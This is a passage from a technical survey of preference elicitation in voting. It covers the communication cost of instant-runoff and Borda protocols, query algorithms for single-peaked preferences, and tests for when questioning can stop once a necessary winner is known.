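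For the rules in the nm row, a protocol that finds the winner may leave most of the ranking undetermined, as the knockout tournament in the previous section did.

### The elimination protocol for IRV

Conitzer and Sandholm gave a protocol for IRV that follows the steps of the count and uses on the order of n(log m)² bits, but they could prove only that n log m bits are necessary.

1. Every voter names their favourite.
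2. If an alternative has more than half of the votes, it wins and the questioning ends.
3. Otherwise the organiser eliminates the alternative with the fewest votes and asks its supporters, and nobody else, for their favourite among those that remain.
4. The organiser repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is a winner.

De Panafieu and colleagues added the early stop in step 2. On the five-voter profile from the first section, the count eliminates d, which has no supporters, and then b, so only voter 5 has to reply again. The protocol uses 11 bits, two for each of the five favourites and one for voter 5's second reply, compared with 25 for five full rankings.

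Voters need to communicate less because each elimination affects only a limited number of them. If j alternatives remain among n voters, the one with the fewest votes has at most n/j, since the lowest score cannot exceed the average. With 1,000 voters and ten alternatives, the largest possible amounts of communication are as follows.

| Stage | Voters who reply, at most | Alternatives to choose from | Bits, at most |
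|---|---|---|---|
| First favourites | 1,000 | 10 | 3,322 |
| First elimination | 100 | 9 | 317 |
| Second | 111 | 8 | 333 |
| Third | 125 | 7 | 351 |
| Fourth | 142 | 6 | 367 |
| Fifth | 166 | 5 | 385 |
| Sixth | 200 | 4 | 400 |
| Seventh | 250 | 3 | 396 |
| Eighth | 333 | 2 | 333 |
| Total | 2,427 | | about 6,200 |

The total is less than a third of the 21,800 bits needed for full rankings. Rounding each reply up to a whole number of bits raises the total to about 7,300 bits. Voters reply at most 2.4 times on average, but a voter whose choices keep being eliminated may have to reply nine times.

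For general m, voters send at most n(1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/m) replies in total after the first stage, which grows like n log m. Each reply takes at most log2 m bits, so the upper bound on communication is of order n(log m)². The same bound covers the entire IRV ranking if the organiser continues to the last elimination instead of stopping early.

The protocol depends on going back to voters after candidates are eliminated. Frank shows that under IRV, any two different rankings lead to different results for some set of other ballots. So if voters could send only one message each, without knowing who had been eliminated, each would have to send a full ranking, which takes 21.8 bits. Under Borda, going back to voters reduces communication by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

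### Why IRV cannot cost much less

In May 2026 de Panafieu and colleagues proved that every protocol for IRV requires communication of at least order n(log m)². Their fooling set starts from an electorate in which every possible ranking is equally common, so all remaining alternatives are tied at every stage. If each tie is broken by eliminating the alphabetically last alternative, the count removes the alternatives in reverse alphabetical order and alternative a wins.

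During this count, a ballot supports a series of alternatives, which de Panafieu and colleagues call its signature. With five alternatives, the ballot c, e, d, a, b counts for c until c is eliminated. By then e and d have also been eliminated, so the ballot passes to a. Its signature is (c, a), the same as that of the ballot c, a, b, d, e. In general, an alternative belongs to the signature if its letter comes earlier in the alphabet than every letter ranked above it.

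Two ballots with the same signature have the same effect on this count, so mixing profiles that differ only by exchanging such ballots cannot produce a new winner. The proof therefore replaces all ballots that share a signature with a single representative, which ranks later letters as high as the signature allows. For the signature (c, a), the representative is c, e, d, a, b.

The replacement leaves the normal count unchanged, and *a* still wins. But it also means that if an alternative is eliminated too early, its ballots pass to the remaining alternative latest in the alphabet, and *a* loses.

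With three alternatives and six voters, the construction looks like this.

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | a, b, c | a, c, b | b, a, c | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| Signature | (a) | (a) | (b, a) | (b, a) | (c, a) | (c, b, a) |
| Profile P | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, b, a |
| Profile Q | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b | b, c, a | c, b, a |
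| P with voter 4 from Q | a, c, b | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b | c, a, b | c, b, a |

Profile P contains the six representatives, and Q is the same except that voters 4 and 5 swap ballots. In both profiles, each alternative has two first places and the tie-break removes c. One of c's ballots goes to a and the other to b, leaving a and b tied 3–3. The tie-break then removes b, so a wins. In the last row, voter 4's ballot comes from Q and the rest come from P. Now b has only one first place and is eliminated first. Its ballot goes to c, which wins by four votes to two.

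The fooling set consists of every way to distribute these six ballots among the six voters. Two of the ballots each appear twice, so there are 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180 distinct profiles. Since log2 180 is about 7.5, every protocol needs at least eight bits. The elimination protocol needs at most 14 bits, two for each favourite and one for each of two later replies.

The argument for any m is similar. Any two different profiles in the set give some voter v ballots with different signatures. Suppose first that these ballots have different favourites. Call the favourite whose letter comes earlier x and the other y, and take the profile in which v supports x. Replacing v's ballot with the one that supports y leaves x one vote short, so x is eliminated first. All the ballots that supported x then pass to the alternative whose letter comes last in the alphabet, because the representatives rank it second.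 That alternative takes a clear lead, gains more votes with each later elimination, and wins.

If the two signatures begin in the same way, the count runs normally until they differ. Then v's vote goes to y instead of x, which leaves x one vote short among the remaining alternatives. The remaining alternative with the latest letter then collects the transfers and wins. It cannot be a, because the signatures could not have differed if only a had remained.

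### The size of the IRV fooling set

The last step is to count the profiles in the fooling set. We number the alternatives from 0 to m − 1, with a as 0. The number of rankings that share a signature is the product of the numbers missing from it. With three alternatives, the signature (a) leaves out 1 and 2, so 1 × 2 = 2 rankings share it, as in the table. If the original electorate has ℓ copies of every ranking, then n = ℓ × m!, and a signature shared by R rankings corresponds to ℓR identical ballots. The fooling set therefore contains n! divided by the product of (ℓR)! over all signatures.

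De Panafieu and colleagues approximate these factorials and find that the natural logarithm of the size is close to n(ln m)²/2 for large elections, or about 0.35 × n(log2 m)² bits. This lower bound has the same order of growth as the elimination protocol, so the communication complexity of IRV is Θ(n(log m)²).

For ten alternatives, the exact count is more informative than the approximation. With one voter for each of the 3,628,800 rankings, the fooling set gives a lower bound of about 6.2 bits per voter, which matches the elimination protocol's maximum before rounding. The two figures agree because the voters' replies in these profiles reveal only their signatures. A better protocol for ten alternatives could noticeably reduce communication only in smaller electorates, and de Panafieu and colleagues suggest studying those cases exactly.

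The lower bound holds under any tie-breaking rule, because a small group of extra voters (55 for ten alternatives) can decide every tie in the order the proof requires once the rest of the electorate is large enough. It also holds for the version of IRV that fills several seats, as long as the number of seats is fixed. It does not hold when preferences are single-peaked, which reduces the communication needed to order n log m.

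De Panafieu and colleagues conclude that it is time to build the elimination protocol into voting platforms. They consider it reasonable for small groups and less important decisions, but unrealistic for large political elections, because voters would have to stay online or come back when prompted. The protocol might suit the city's consultation, where 20 proposals would require at most about 9.7 bits per resident, compared with 61 for a full ranking.

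### From bits to comparisons

A comparison supplies at most one bit, so every lower bound in bits is also a lower bound on comparisons. For example, a rule that requires 9,235 bits in the worst case requires at least 9,235 comparisons.

The upper bounds don't carry over in the same way. Naming a favourite among ten alternatives takes log2 10 bits, or about 3.3, but finding it takes nine pairwise comparisons, because each comparison rules out only one alternative. Four yes-or-no questions would be enough if they could take the form "is your favourite among these five?", which halves the possibilities.

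Brandt and colleagues point out that asking a voter for the best of k alternatives gives the same information as k − 1 comparisons, but the organiser cannot know in advance which comparisons those will be.

The following table gives the most that 1,000 voters have to supply for ten alternatives under the protocols described so far.

| Rule | Bits | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3,322 | 9,000 |
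| Plurality with runoff | 4,322 | 10,000 |
| IRV | 6,200 | 14,100 |
| Voting tree | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Condorcet winner, if there is one | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | 21,800 | 22,000 |

The IRV figure of 14,100 is based on voters starting over whenever their choice is eliminated. An organiser who keeps a record of their earlier comparisons can often reuse some of them. Even without reuse, the total stays below 2nm for any number of alternatives.

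The savings are smaller in comparisons than in bits. IRV takes less than a third as many bits as full rankings, but nearly two thirds as many comparisons. With ten alternatives, plurality takes about a third as many bits as a knockout, but the same number of comparisons. A platform using a rule based on favourites would do better to let people pick from a list than to show them pairs.

Finding a voter's full ranking takes almost as many comparisons as bits, because a good sorting method chooses comparisons that split the remaining possible rankings nearly in half. Borda, Copeland and ranked pairs therefore need Θ(nm log m) comparisons, the same order as the number of bits. To guarantee the result under one of these rules, whatever the voters' preferences, an organiser cannot do substantially better than to sort every voter's ranking.

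Neither measure reflects how hard a question is to answer. A voter with a clear favourite can quickly pick it from a list of ten, even though that answer carries more than three times as much information as the answer to a pairwise comparison.

### Easy electorates

A worst-case bound shows that at least one electorate must communicate a lot, but it doesn't show that most must. The Borda fooling set for 1,000 voters and ten alternatives contains only about one in 2^12,556 of all possible profiles. Other profiles may require as much communication, but the proof doesn't show how many. In the IRV fooling set, every alternative is tied at every stage, and with ten alternatives the construction requires more than 3.6 million voters.

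A clear lead can make the result certain much sooner. Suppose 901 of the 1,000 voters have named alternative a as their favourite and the organiser knows nothing else. Under Borda, a leads every rival by at least one point on each of those ballots, for a total lead of at least 901 points. The other 99 voters can reduce that lead by at most nine points each, or 891 points in total. Alternative a is therefore certain to win, and the organiser has collected only about 3,000 bits, 14 per cent of what full rankings would take. Under IRV or Bucklin, a would be certain to win once 501 voters had named it as their favourite.

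Brandt and colleagues warn that protocols with the best worst case may collect more information than they need in practice. The halving method for Bucklin is an example. With ten alternatives, it begins by asking every voter to mark their top five, which takes ten bits per voter. If 600 of the 1,000 voters have the same favourite, asking for favourites first would settle the winner with 3.3 bits per voter.

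## How far does known structure in preferences reduce the number of comparisons?

The bounds in the previous section apply when each voter may hold any of the m! rankings, but an organiser may know enough about the alternatives to rule out most rankings. Suppose the city has approved one project and asks residents how much to spend on it, from 1 to 20 million in whole millions. A resident whose favourite is 13 million will probably prefer 14 million over 18 million, and 10 million over 5 million. If the organiser can rely on this pattern, one answer can settle several other pairs.

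### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences like these are single-peaked, as in the earlier example with three budgets, and the peak is the voter's favourite. The condition doesn't determine how a voter compares alternatives on opposite sides of the peak, so the resident with a peak of 13 may still rank 20 above 12. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a graph of such preferences as having no valleys, which means that no voter ranks the middle one of any three alternatives last.

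Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk (2008), in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, counted 2^(m−1) rankings of m options that are single-peaked on a given line. For 20 budgets, that is 524,288 of the 2.4 quintillion possible rankings, so the lower bound on comparisons per voter drops from 62 to 19.

Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles. If the options are budgets of 5, 10 and 15 million, single-peaked preferences never put 10 last. Anyone who prefers 5 to 10 must therefore prefer 10 to 15, and so also 5 to 15. If a majority prefers 5 to 10, at least as large a majority prefers 5 to 15, so the cycle "5 beats 10, 10 beats 15, 15 beats 5" cannot occur. The same argument starting from 15 rules out the reverse cycle. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three. The majority results therefore form a ranking, which is the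 group's natural aggregate ranking.

The majority winner is the median of the voters' peaks. If the median peak is a budget of 9 million, more than half of the voters have a peak of 9 or less, and all of them prefer 9 to any larger budget. More than half also have a peak of 9 or more, so 9 beats every smaller budget too.

### Questioning a voter when the order is known

Conitzer gives an algorithm that starts by finding the peak through binary search. The organiser asks a resident to compare the two middle budgets, 10 and 11 million. If the resident prefers 11, the peak is 11 or more, and the next question compares 15 with 16. Each answer halves the range, so finding the peak among 20 budgets takes at most five questions.

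Second place must go to one of the peak's two neighbours, and one question decides which. Third place goes to the nearest unranked budget on one side or the other, and one more question decides which. When the organiser reaches either end of the line, the remaining budgets follow in order without further questions. A resident whose peak is 20 million answers no more questions after the binary search.

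For m alternatives, the total is at most m − 2 + ⌈log2 m⌉ questions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 20 alternatives this is 23 questions, compared with 62 for an arbitrary ranking.

The organiser can slightly reduce the maximum number of questions by using another result by Escoffier and colleagues, that a voter's last choice is always at one end of the line. The organiser asks which of the two end budgets the resident likes less, puts that one last, removes it and repeats. This takes exactly m − 1 questions, or 19 for the city, which matches the lower bound. But it finds the favourite only at the end, while binary search finds it first.

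### When nobody knows the order

For political candidates or possible meeting places, the organiser may suspect that a line exists without knowing it. Conitzer adds that voters may see an order entered in advance as an attempt to influence them. If the line is unknown, the first voter's ranking can be anything, because every ranking is single-peaked on some line, so finding that ranking takes an ordinary sort. That one ranking is enough to reduce the number of comparisons needed from each later voter.

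1. The organiser finds the new voter's peak by comparing each alternative with the best so far, which takes m − 1 questions.
2. Next come the alternatives that lie between the two voters' peaks. Only those that the first voter ranks above the new voter's peak can do so. The organiser asks the new voter to compare each of these with the first voter's peak, and those that the new voter prefers lie between the peaks. This takes at most m − 2 questions. The two voters rank this group in exactly opposite orders, so its order needs no questions.
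3. The organiser inserts the other alternatives in the order in which the first voter ranks them. Each takes one question if it belongs at the bottom of the list so far. If it belongs higher up, the organiser works down the list to find its place. Everything inserted later must go below that place, so the search never has to go back over the same ground. This step takes at most (m − 2) + (m − 1) questions.

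In Conitzer's example, the first voter ranks six alternatives a, d, f, b, c, e, and the second ranks them c, e, b, f, a, d. Five questions identify c as the second voter's peak. Three more, comparing d, f and b with a, show that b and f lie between the two voters' peaks, which gives the partial ranking c, b, f, a. One question puts d at the bottom. Two more show that the second voter prefers e to both d and b, which places e directly after c.

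The bounds add up to 4m − 6 questions per voter. This total grows more slowly than m log m, but the constant is large. For 20 alternatives, the upper bound is 74 questions, while a good sorting method needs at most 62. The bound is lower than log2(m!) only when there are at least 36 alternatives. For 100 alternatives, the bound is 394 and log2(m!) is about 525.

The algorithm usually does better than its guarantee. In Conitzer's simulations, it needed about 3m questions on average. This was clearly fewer than merge sort needed, and the known-order algorithm needed fewer than either. Each data point averages only five runs, and every simulated voter was exactly single-peaked.

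An organiser might instead get full rankings from the first few voters, use them to work out the line, and then ask everyone else the 19 questions needed once the line is known. Escoffier and colleagues give a fast method for finding a line that fits a set of rankings or showing that none exists. No line fits if three different alternatives are each somebody's last choice, and this part of the test is easy to do by hand. But a few rankings may fit many lines. In one of their examples, two voters' rankings of seven alternatives fit eight lines. With 20 alternatives, even eight different rankings can leave as many as 131,072 possible lines.

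### Comparisons needed for the aggregate ranking

The majority results alone determine the aggregate ranking. Even so, Conitzer proved that finding only the aggregate ranking, instead of every voter's full ranking, reduces the number of comparisons by at most a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even if the organiser knows the order along the line and can move back and forth between voters.

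The proof is easiest to follow as a choice of where to put a fire station along a road. Suppose 101 voters all live within 1 km of the town hall and prefer nearer sites. The 20 possible sites lie about 10, 20, and so on up to 100 km from the town hall, with one to the west and one to the east at each distance. The organiser knows each position only to within 1 km.

Everyone ranks both 10 km sites above both 20 km sites, and those above both 30 km sites. The only open question is which site wins within each of the ten pairs. Suppose every answer favours the western site, and that for the 10 km pair only 50 voters have answered. The following positions are still possible:

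| | Distance to western site | Distance to eastern site | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 voters who answered, 1 km west of the hall | 10 km | 11 km | West |
| 51 voters not yet asked, 0.1 km west of the hall | 10.9 km | 10.1 km | East |

Here the western site is 11 km from the town hall and the eastern one 10 km. The eastern site would win by 51 to 50, although all the answers so far favour the western one. In the other nine pairs both sites are equally far from the hall, so all voters prefer the western one, as their answers indicated. The organiser therefore needs at least 51 answers for each of the ten pairs, or 510 in total. In general, the worst case requires at least (n + 1)/2 answers for each of m/2 pairs, or (n + 1)m/4 in total.

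This bound holds even when voters rank sites strictly by distance. If their preferences only have to be single-peaked, a voter can order any of the ten pairs either way. The first 100 answers on every pair may then split 50–50, so the organiser needs all 101 answers for each pair, or 1,010 in total.

Conitzer's known-order algorithm finds all 101 rankings with at most 101 × 23 = 2,323 comparisons. Starting with the two ends of the line and working inwards takes 101 × 19 = 1,919. Sorting without using the order along the line would take up to 6,262.

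Finding only the winner takes far fewer comparisons, because the organiser needs just the peaks. Binary search finds all of them with at most 101 × 5 = 505 comparisons. The gap grows with m, since finding the winner takes on the order of n log m comparisons and finding the whole ranking takes on the order of nm.

### Known numerical positions

The lower bound in the fire station example depends on uncertainty about the sites' positions. If the organiser knows the exact positions and voters rank strictly by distance, each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two sites the voter is on. Conitzer's third algorithm lists the midpoints of all pairs of sites and runs a binary search on them.

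In an example adapted from the paper, five sites lie at 2, 42, 46, 78 and 92 km along a road, and a voter lives at 52 km. The midpoints of the ten pairs are 22, 24, 40, 44, 47, 60, 62, 67, 69 and 85. The organiser first asks about the sites at 2 and 92, whose midpoint is 47. The voter prefers 92 and so lives beyond 47. The voter also prefers 46 to 78, and so lives below 62, and prefers 42 to 78, and so lives below 60. No midpoint lies between 47 and 60, so these three answers determine the whole ranking: 46, 42, 78, 92, 2.

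Twenty alternatives on a line have 190 pairwise midpoints, which divide the line into 191 stretches, each with its own ranking. Eight questions are enough to find a voter's stretch. With m alternatives, the algorithm needs at most 2⌈log2 m⌉ questions per voter, so the total for n voters is of order n log m.

| Task for 101 voters and 20 alternatives | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Winner, known order | At most 505 |
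| Aggregate ranking, known positions, voters rank by distance | At most 808 |
| Aggregate ranking, known order | Between 1,010 and 1,919 in the worst case |
| All rankings, no structure | At most 6,262 |

Assuming that voters rank options by distance is much stronger than assuming that their preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer describes a voter who wants a budget as large as possible up to 500, but would rather have 0 than 501 because the extra would come out of another project. This voter's preferences are single-peaked, but the midpoint algorithm would wrongly rank 501 above 0 because 501 is closer to the peak of 500.

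### Instant-runoff voting on a line

In general, IRV needs on the order of n(log m)² bits, because each voter whose favourite is eliminated must name a new one from all the remaining alternatives. De Panafieu and colleagues point out that on a known line, the new favourite must be the nearest surviving alternative to the left or right of the one just eliminated. The voter can therefore identify it with one bit instead of up to log2 m.

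Voters send n log2 m bits to name their first favourites and at most n(1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/3) bits after that. For 1,000 voters and ten alternatives, the maximum falls from about 6,200 bits to about 4,750. The number of comparisons falls more, from 14,100 to about 5,400, because binary search finds a favourite among ten in four questions instead of nine.

The total is of order n log m, the same as for plurality, and de Panafieu and colleagues proved that no protocol can improve on that order. In each profile in their fooling set, every alternative is the peak of the same number of voters. Mixing two such profiles can leave one alternative a vote short and change the winner, so a protocol has to distinguish nearly all the ways of assigning peaks to voters.

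### Trees and several features

Some alternatives, such as stations on a rail network, fit a tree better than a line. *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees* (Dey and Misra, 2016) shows that if voters' preferences are single-peaked along every path through a tree, learning the rankings of n voters over m alternatives takes on the order of nm log ℓ comparisons, where ℓ is the number of end points of the tree. A line has two end points, so the number is again of order nm. If nearly every alternative is an end point, it rises to order nm log m, the same as sorting each voter's ranking without using the structure.

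Alternatives may also differ in several respects. Suppose the city describes each proposed park by its size and its distance from the centre, so each park is a point on a plane. Each resident has an ideal point and prefers parks nearer to it. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) analyses this model for any number of features d, assuming that the organiser knows each alternative's position.

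Comparing two parks shows which side of a dividing line the resident's ideal point is on, the line of points equally far from both parks. The lines for all pairs cut the plane into regions, and everyone in the same region has the same ranking. The number of regions Q(m, d) follows from adding one alternative at a time:

Q(m, d) = Q(m − 1, d) + (m − 1) × Q(m − 1, d − 1)

with Q(1, d) = Q(m, 0) = 1. For a fixed d it grows like m^(2d), so the organiser needs on the order of 2d log2 m questions. For 20 alternatives, the recursion gives these figures:

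| Features | Possible rankings | Questions needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 8 |
| 2 | 17,006 | 15 |
| 3 | 937,556 | 20 |
| No structure | 2.4 quintillion | 62 |

Binary search reaches the bound when there is one feature, but with two or more the bound may be unattainable. Jamieson and Nowak place the alternatives along a parabola so that one region has m − 1 sides. Each side corresponds to a comparison whose result does not follow from the others, so a voter in that region has to make at least m − 1 comparisons.

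The average number of questions is far lower. The algorithm takes the alternatives in random order and asks a question only if earlier answers don't already settle it. Once it has ranked k alternatives, the voter's ideal point lies in a region that is usually small, and the chance that a new dividing line crosses that region is at most of order d/k². Adding the next alternative brings k new comparisons, so it takes on the order of d/k questions on average. The total for all m alternatives is of order d log m. The result assumes that all the possible rankings are equally likely, though it extends to cases where none is overwhelmingly likely. In simulations with 100 alternatives and up to 100 features, the number of questions never exceeded twice the lower bound.

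These savings depend on choosing each question based on earlier answers. If the organiser picks pairs of the 20 parks at random, they need at least 135 of the 190 pairs to have an even chance of determining a resident's ranking.

### How often real preferences fit

Conitzer considers single-peaked preferences more plausible for numerical choices, such as budgets, than for elections, where a candidate's charm or a second political issue can matter as much as their position on the left-right spectrum. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) proves that such preferences are very unlikely if every ranking is equally probable.

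Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, tested two constituencies in Ireland's 2002 general election. Among voters who had ranked every candidate, they looked for the line that fitted the most. In Dublin West, with nine candidates, the best line fitted 109 of 3,800 voters, or 2.9 per cent. In Dublin North, with twelve, it fitted 14 voters, or 0.4 per cent. Aggressive approximations, such as ignoring misplaced candidates on each ballot, raised the shares only to about 50 and 25 per cent.

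Two lines at once fitted many more voters, 65.7 per cent in Dublin West and 47.3 per cent in Dublin North. But the two-dimensional condition is weak, because it applies only when one candidate lies between the voter's favourite and another candidate on both lines. In a five-candidate example from Sui and colleagues, this happens for only one set of three candidates. Because the condition rules out so little, an organiser can infer few answers from it without asking voters. Conitzer also notes that majority cycles can return in two dimensions.

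Deliberation may make preferences more structured. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) found that preferences moved closer to single-peakedness after groups of citizens discussed an issue at length in Deliberative Polls.

Majority cycles are rare in real elections even though few voters' rankings fit a single line. Simulations show a similar pattern when preferences are only roughly single-peaked. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) built electorates from American survey data, including voters who ranked only some of the candidates. More than 99 per cent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner. An organiser who sees no cycles therefore can't conclude that the voters are single-peaked, or that the shorter questionnaires will record their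 rankings correctly.

### When the assumption is wrong

A single unusual preference can make the known-order algorithm's ranking badly wrong. Conitzer imagines eight candidates numbered from left to right and a very left-wing voter who is friends with candidate 5. The voter's ranking is 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, only one swap away from single-peaked. The first question compares 4 with 5. The voter picks 5, and the binary search rules out the left half. It identifies 5 as the peak, and the algorithm returns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8. Nine of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.36, and the voter's favourite is in fifth place.

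Working inwards from the ends would misorder only candidates 4 and 5 for this voter. But if the friend were candidate 8 and the voter ranked 8 first, followed by 1, 2, 3 and the rest, the method would return the order 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

The group result can fail too. Suppose three voters rank budgets of 10, 20 and 30 million, and two of them think a half-funded project is worse than either a small one or a complete one. Those two rank the budgets 10 > 30 > 20 and 30 > 10 > 20, and the third ranks them 20 > 10 > 30. The median peak is 20, but 20 loses to each of the other budgets by two votes to one.

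An organiser can check each ranking by asking the voter to confirm every neighbouring pair in it, and sort from scratch if any answer is unexpected. Conitzer shows that if a share α of voters do not have single-peaked preferences, this method takes on the order of m + αm log m questions per voter on average for m alternatives. With 20 alternatives, finding and checking a ranking takes at most 23 + 19 = 42 questions, and sorting from scratch after a failed check takes up to 62 more. The method is guaranteed to take fewer questions on average than sorting every voter's ranking from scratch only if fewer than about a third of voters lack single-peaked preferences. With nine alternatives, as in Dublin West, finding and checking a ranking can take 19 questions, as many as a full sort needs.

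Checking also removes most of the benefit of known numerical positions, because confirming a ranking takes m − 1 questions however quickly the organiser guessed it. Conitzer mentions that the organiser could instead accept only single-peaked ballots. This guarantees an aggregate ranking without cycles but forces some voters to misreport their preferences.

Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of their method that tolerates wrong answers, using human judgements of how similar 100 sonar recordings sounded. A two-dimensional map of the recordings, fitted to the full data, did not match 23 per cent of the judgements. The algorithm used 14.5 per cent of the pairs on average, and its results did not match 31 per cent of the judgements, so most of the error came from the map rather than the missing answers. It needed about 700 comparisons per ranking, more than the maximum of 573 that merge sort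 needs for 100 items, although merge sort has no protection against wrong answers.

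## When can questioning stop before the rankings are complete?

An organiser who knows nothing about the structure of preferences can still ask fewer questions by checking, after each answer, whether the missing answers could change the result. In the five-voter profile from the first section, three of voter 5's five answers were enough to determine the Borda winner. The number of questions saved depends on how close the contest is, the voting rule, and how well the organiser chooses each question.

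### Possible and necessary winners

Xia and Conitzer point out that questioning can stop exactly when there is a necessary winner, an alternative that wins in every completion of the voters' partial rankings. A possible winner is one that wins in at least one completion. Konczak and Lang introduced both terms in 2005. A group that accepts ties can sometimes stop earlier, once some alternative comes first, alone or tied, in every completion.

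Boutilier and Rosenschein's example with 144 completions, from their chapter in the handbook edited by Brandt and colleagues, shows how the test works under Borda. The organiser knows the following about four voters and four alternatives.

| Voter | Known so far | Possible rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1 |
| 2 | a above b | 12 |
| 3 | b above a, c above d | 6 |
| 4 | a first, b last | 2 |

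Each alternative has a lowest and a highest score that it can still reach. Alternative a gets three points each from voters 1 and 4, at least one from voter 2 (because b is below it), and possibly none from voter 3, so its lowest score is 7. The ranges are 7 to 11 for a, 3 to 7 for b, 3 to 9 for c and 1 to 7 for d. Questioning could stop if a's lowest score were above every rival's highest, but c can still reach 9, so the ranges alone don't show that it can stop.

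These ranges can make a contest look more open than it is. They allow a tie between a and b at seven points each, but b gets its maximum of two points from voter 2 only if that voter puts a first. An exact test therefore considers both alternatives together. For each rival, the organiser completes every ballot in the way that most favours the rival over a, then adds up the differences in points between the two.

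| Rival | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Largest possible lead over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | −1 | −1 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| c | −2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| d | −3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Alternative b can never catch a, d can at best draw level with it, and c can still finish two points ahead. If the organiser asks voter 3 to compare a with c and the voter prefers a, that answer completes the voter's ranking as b, a, c, d. On this ballot, c could have finished three points ahead of a but now finishes one point behind, so its largest possible overall lead falls from 2 to −2. The other two rivals now can't catch a, and a wins in all 24 remaining completions. If voter 3 had preferred c, the contest between a and c would still be open.

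### Making the whole ranking certain

After voter 3's answer, a is certain to win, but the rest of the order is uncertain because c can still finish two points ahead of b, or b four points ahead of c.

To test a whole Borda ranking, the organiser can take the order from any one completion and apply the same test to each pair of neighbours. The order is the same in every completion if and only if no alternative can tie or overtake the one directly above it. For 20 proposals, this takes 19 pairwise tests, the same number as checking one proposal against all its rivals. The full ranking is much less likely to pass, because even the neighbours with the closest scores must be unable to tie or change places.

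Suppose the city collects complete ballots from one resident after another. Each resident who has not yet answered could reduce the gap between two proposals by 19 points, by putting the lower-scoring of the two first and the higher-scoring one last. Among the ballots already collected, the smallest gap between neighbouring proposals can average at most one point per ballot, because the highest and lowest total scores differ by at most 19 points per ballot and there are 19 gaps between them. With 1,000 residents, the city therefore needs at least 951 ballots before the whole order can be certain, even if all the ballots so far are identical. The winner can be certain after only 656 ballots if every resident so far has put the same proposal first and the other 19 have equal total scores.

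A group may need only a shortlist. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) studies how hard it is to compute which alternatives must, or can, finish among the top k under scoring rules.

### Rules with a hard stopping test

Under Borda, every ballot adds its own points to the difference between two alternatives, so the organiser can complete each ballot separately and the test is fast. Under Copeland, a change to one ballot matters only if it reverses a majority, so the best way to complete that ballot depends on the others. Xia and Conitzer worked out how hard the test is for most common rules.

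| Difficulty of the stopping test | Rules |
|---|---|
| Fast | Plurality, Borda and other scoring rules, Bucklin, minimax |
| coNP-complete | IRV, Copeland, ranked pairs, voting trees |

For the rules in the second row, a single way of completing the rankings that gives a different winner shows that questioning must continue, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Plurality with runoff belongs in the first row if the organiser wants a sole winner and in the second if a tie for first place is enough.

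Finding possible winners is often harder than finding necessary ones. The organiser can show that a is not a necessary winner by finding a completion in which at least one rival overtakes it, but showing that a is a possible winner requires a single completion that puts it ahead of all its rivals. *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) summarises the results for scoring rules that follow a consistent pattern as the number of alternatives grows. The necessary-winner test is fast for all of these rules, but the possible-winner test is fast only for plurality and veto, which gives a point to every alternative except a voter's last choice. Xia and Conitzer found a mistake in Konczak and Lang's earlier proof that both tests were fast for every scoring rule.

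The difficulty of the stopping test also depends on whether complete ballots or individual comparisons are missing. For organisers who collect one complete ballot at a time, Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Vote Elicitation* that the test is hard for IRV even when only one ballot is missing, but they found a fast test for Copeland. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, listed Copeland as easy for missing comparisons as well, which conflicts with Xia and Conitzer's proof that this version is coNP-complete.

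Walsh's example is a knockout with weighted votes, as at a shareholders' meeting. Alternatives a and b meet first, the winner meets c, and the winner of that contest meets d. Suppose all the incomplete ballots put a above c, with enough weight for a to beat c. For c to win the knockout, b must therefore beat a, and c must then beat b. But no incomplete ballot can help with both, because ranking c above b and b above a would put c above a. In Walsh's construction, c can win only if these ballots can be split into two groups of equal total weight, and deciding whether such a split exists is a well-known hard problem. If whole ballots are missing instead, testing whether questioning can stop is fast.

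Single-peaked preferences make the knockout test fast again, because the median alternative beats all the others. Walsh proved that the test is still hard for IRV under these preferences when votes have weights, even with only three alternatives.

These results apply to finding the earliest moment at which questioning could stop. An organiser can always use a simpler test, such as the early stop in the elimination protocol for IRV, and stop a little late.

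Choosing whom to ask is hard even for rules with a fast stopping test. Conitzer and Sandholm considered an organiser who already knows every ballot and wants to find the smallest set that proves the result. This problem is NP-complete for Borda, Copeland, minimax and approval voting, in which voters approve as many alternatives as they like. For plurality, the organiser can solve it easily by starting with the winner's supporters and, if their ballots are not enough, adding supporters of each rival in turn.

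### Choosing questions by regret

The best order of questions is hard to compute, so Lu and Boutilier (2011), in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, proposed a rule of thumb based on the maximum regret of each choice. A choice's maximum regret is its worst-case shortfall in points.

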